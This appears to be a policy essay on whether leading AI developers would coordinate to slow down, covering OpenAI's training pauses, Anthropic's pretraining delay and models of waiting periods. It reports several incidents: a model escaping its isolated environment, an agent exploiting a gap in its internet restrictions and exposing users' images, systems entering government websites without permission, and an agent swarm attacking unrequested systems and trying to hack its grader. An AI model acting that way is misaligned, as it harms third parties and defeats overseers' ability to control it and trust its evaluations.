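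OpenAI's message is closer to what a player in an assurance game would say. Altman and Brockman say that shared standards are essential so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. A developer might say this because it wanted to hold back if others did, or because it expected that the standards would never be adopted. 凤凰网 notes that the proposal does not explain how the limits would be enforced or mention a role for government.

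The companies may not be free to settle such details among themselves. Amodei writes that some helpful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He probably means competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. The students in the chip game could exchange exact figures before they bought anything, but AI companies might need government permission to do the same. The government has so far shown little interest in slowing them down.

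There has been more progress on letting outsiders see what companies do. Anthropic has begun to give embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for an outside organization, much the same access as employees. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could help rivals recognize an emergency at about the same time, but they don't oblige anyone to stop when one occurs.

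### What the companies have done

OpenAI halted some of its development months before Anthropic did. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August 2026 the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluating its most capable model, and that it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

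凤凰网 describes a series of incidents before the September pause. In one, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions on internet access and used it to reach public chatbot services, which exposed users' images. In others, OpenAI's systems entered government websites without permission.

These pauses are the best evidence so far that a leading developer will stop valuable work when something goes visibly wrong. They also fit the idea that limited accidents can prompt early action if they hurt the company responsible. But OpenAI was dealing with failures of its own systems, which could have led to lawsuits and driven away customers, so it had a good reason to stop even if it didn't care about a shared catastrophe or trust its rivals.

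On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

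Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The modeled effect is small mainly because a company can continue its research while it postpones a training run. The estimate excludes the effect of moving 100 people to safety work, which could postpone those capabilities further.

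Anthropic's 14-day wait could matter more if the company kept it up as AI took over more of AI research. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of a 60-day wait on when superintelligence arrives. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's.

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
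|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. The delay is still fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model is right. But if the estimates are roughly correct, even the longer wait would provide only about a third of the first extra year Amodei hopes for.

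Gan's model gives a further reason for caution, because restraint by one side can make matters worse if it comes at the wrong time. If a foreign rival keeps racing, a rule that delays the use of new models in research lowers the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the total chance of one worldwide. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the rival can catch up and run very capable systems of its own.

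OpenAI responded to Anthropic's announcement within hours with its proposal for limits and the news of its September pause, but it did not announce a matching delay. Players in the experiments tended to match what others had paid, whereas OpenAI's response was mostly verbal. It is too early to conclude much from this, because companies can't rearrange a training schedule in a day and OpenAI could argue that it had already done its share by pausing in September.

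### Why these events are not a test of an emergency

Anthropic's delay is weak evidence of what rivals would do if they all believed a disaster was close. Amodei says that neither a safety incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. A rival that saw no emergency had no special reason to follow, so if it did not delay too, that would not show that it would carry on in a real emergency.

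The delay was also much milder than a halt. As Rojas notes, Anthropic's existing models remain available, so the company did not give up its current income. A company that will postpone one training run by six weeks might still refuse to stop all its research for two years or to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

Restraint may also bring Anthropic benefits that the games leave out. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by behaving responsibly and its competitors then copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. If he is right, safety measures can spread without any agreement. This seems most likely for measures that cost a company less than the recruits they attract are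 worth, and a long halt would cost more than that.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also draws others into racing towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that an example has more force when the leading company sets it, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So a leader that sets a good example on safety may still leave everyone with less time.

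An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came closer to a shared alarm. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He wrote that every leading developer should act as if this had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Yet he explicitly did not propose a halt, and the only step Anthropic took alone at that time was to admit the evaluators. This is some evidence that a company does not stop because of a rival's accident, even one it takes very seriously. But the accident did little economic damage, and Amodei's fear was about what a more capable swarm might do later.

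Lifland's proposal would be a more informative test. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would be acting like a player who makes a large payment in the first round and then watches what the others do.

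Gan's figures suggest that a country could make such an opening move at less risk than a company could. In his example, the trailing country takes 12 months to catch a paused leader because about four fifths of its initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and this benefit shrinks as the gap closes. A rival with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months. American companies are often closer together than that, so one of them could lose its lead before it learned whether the others meant to follow.
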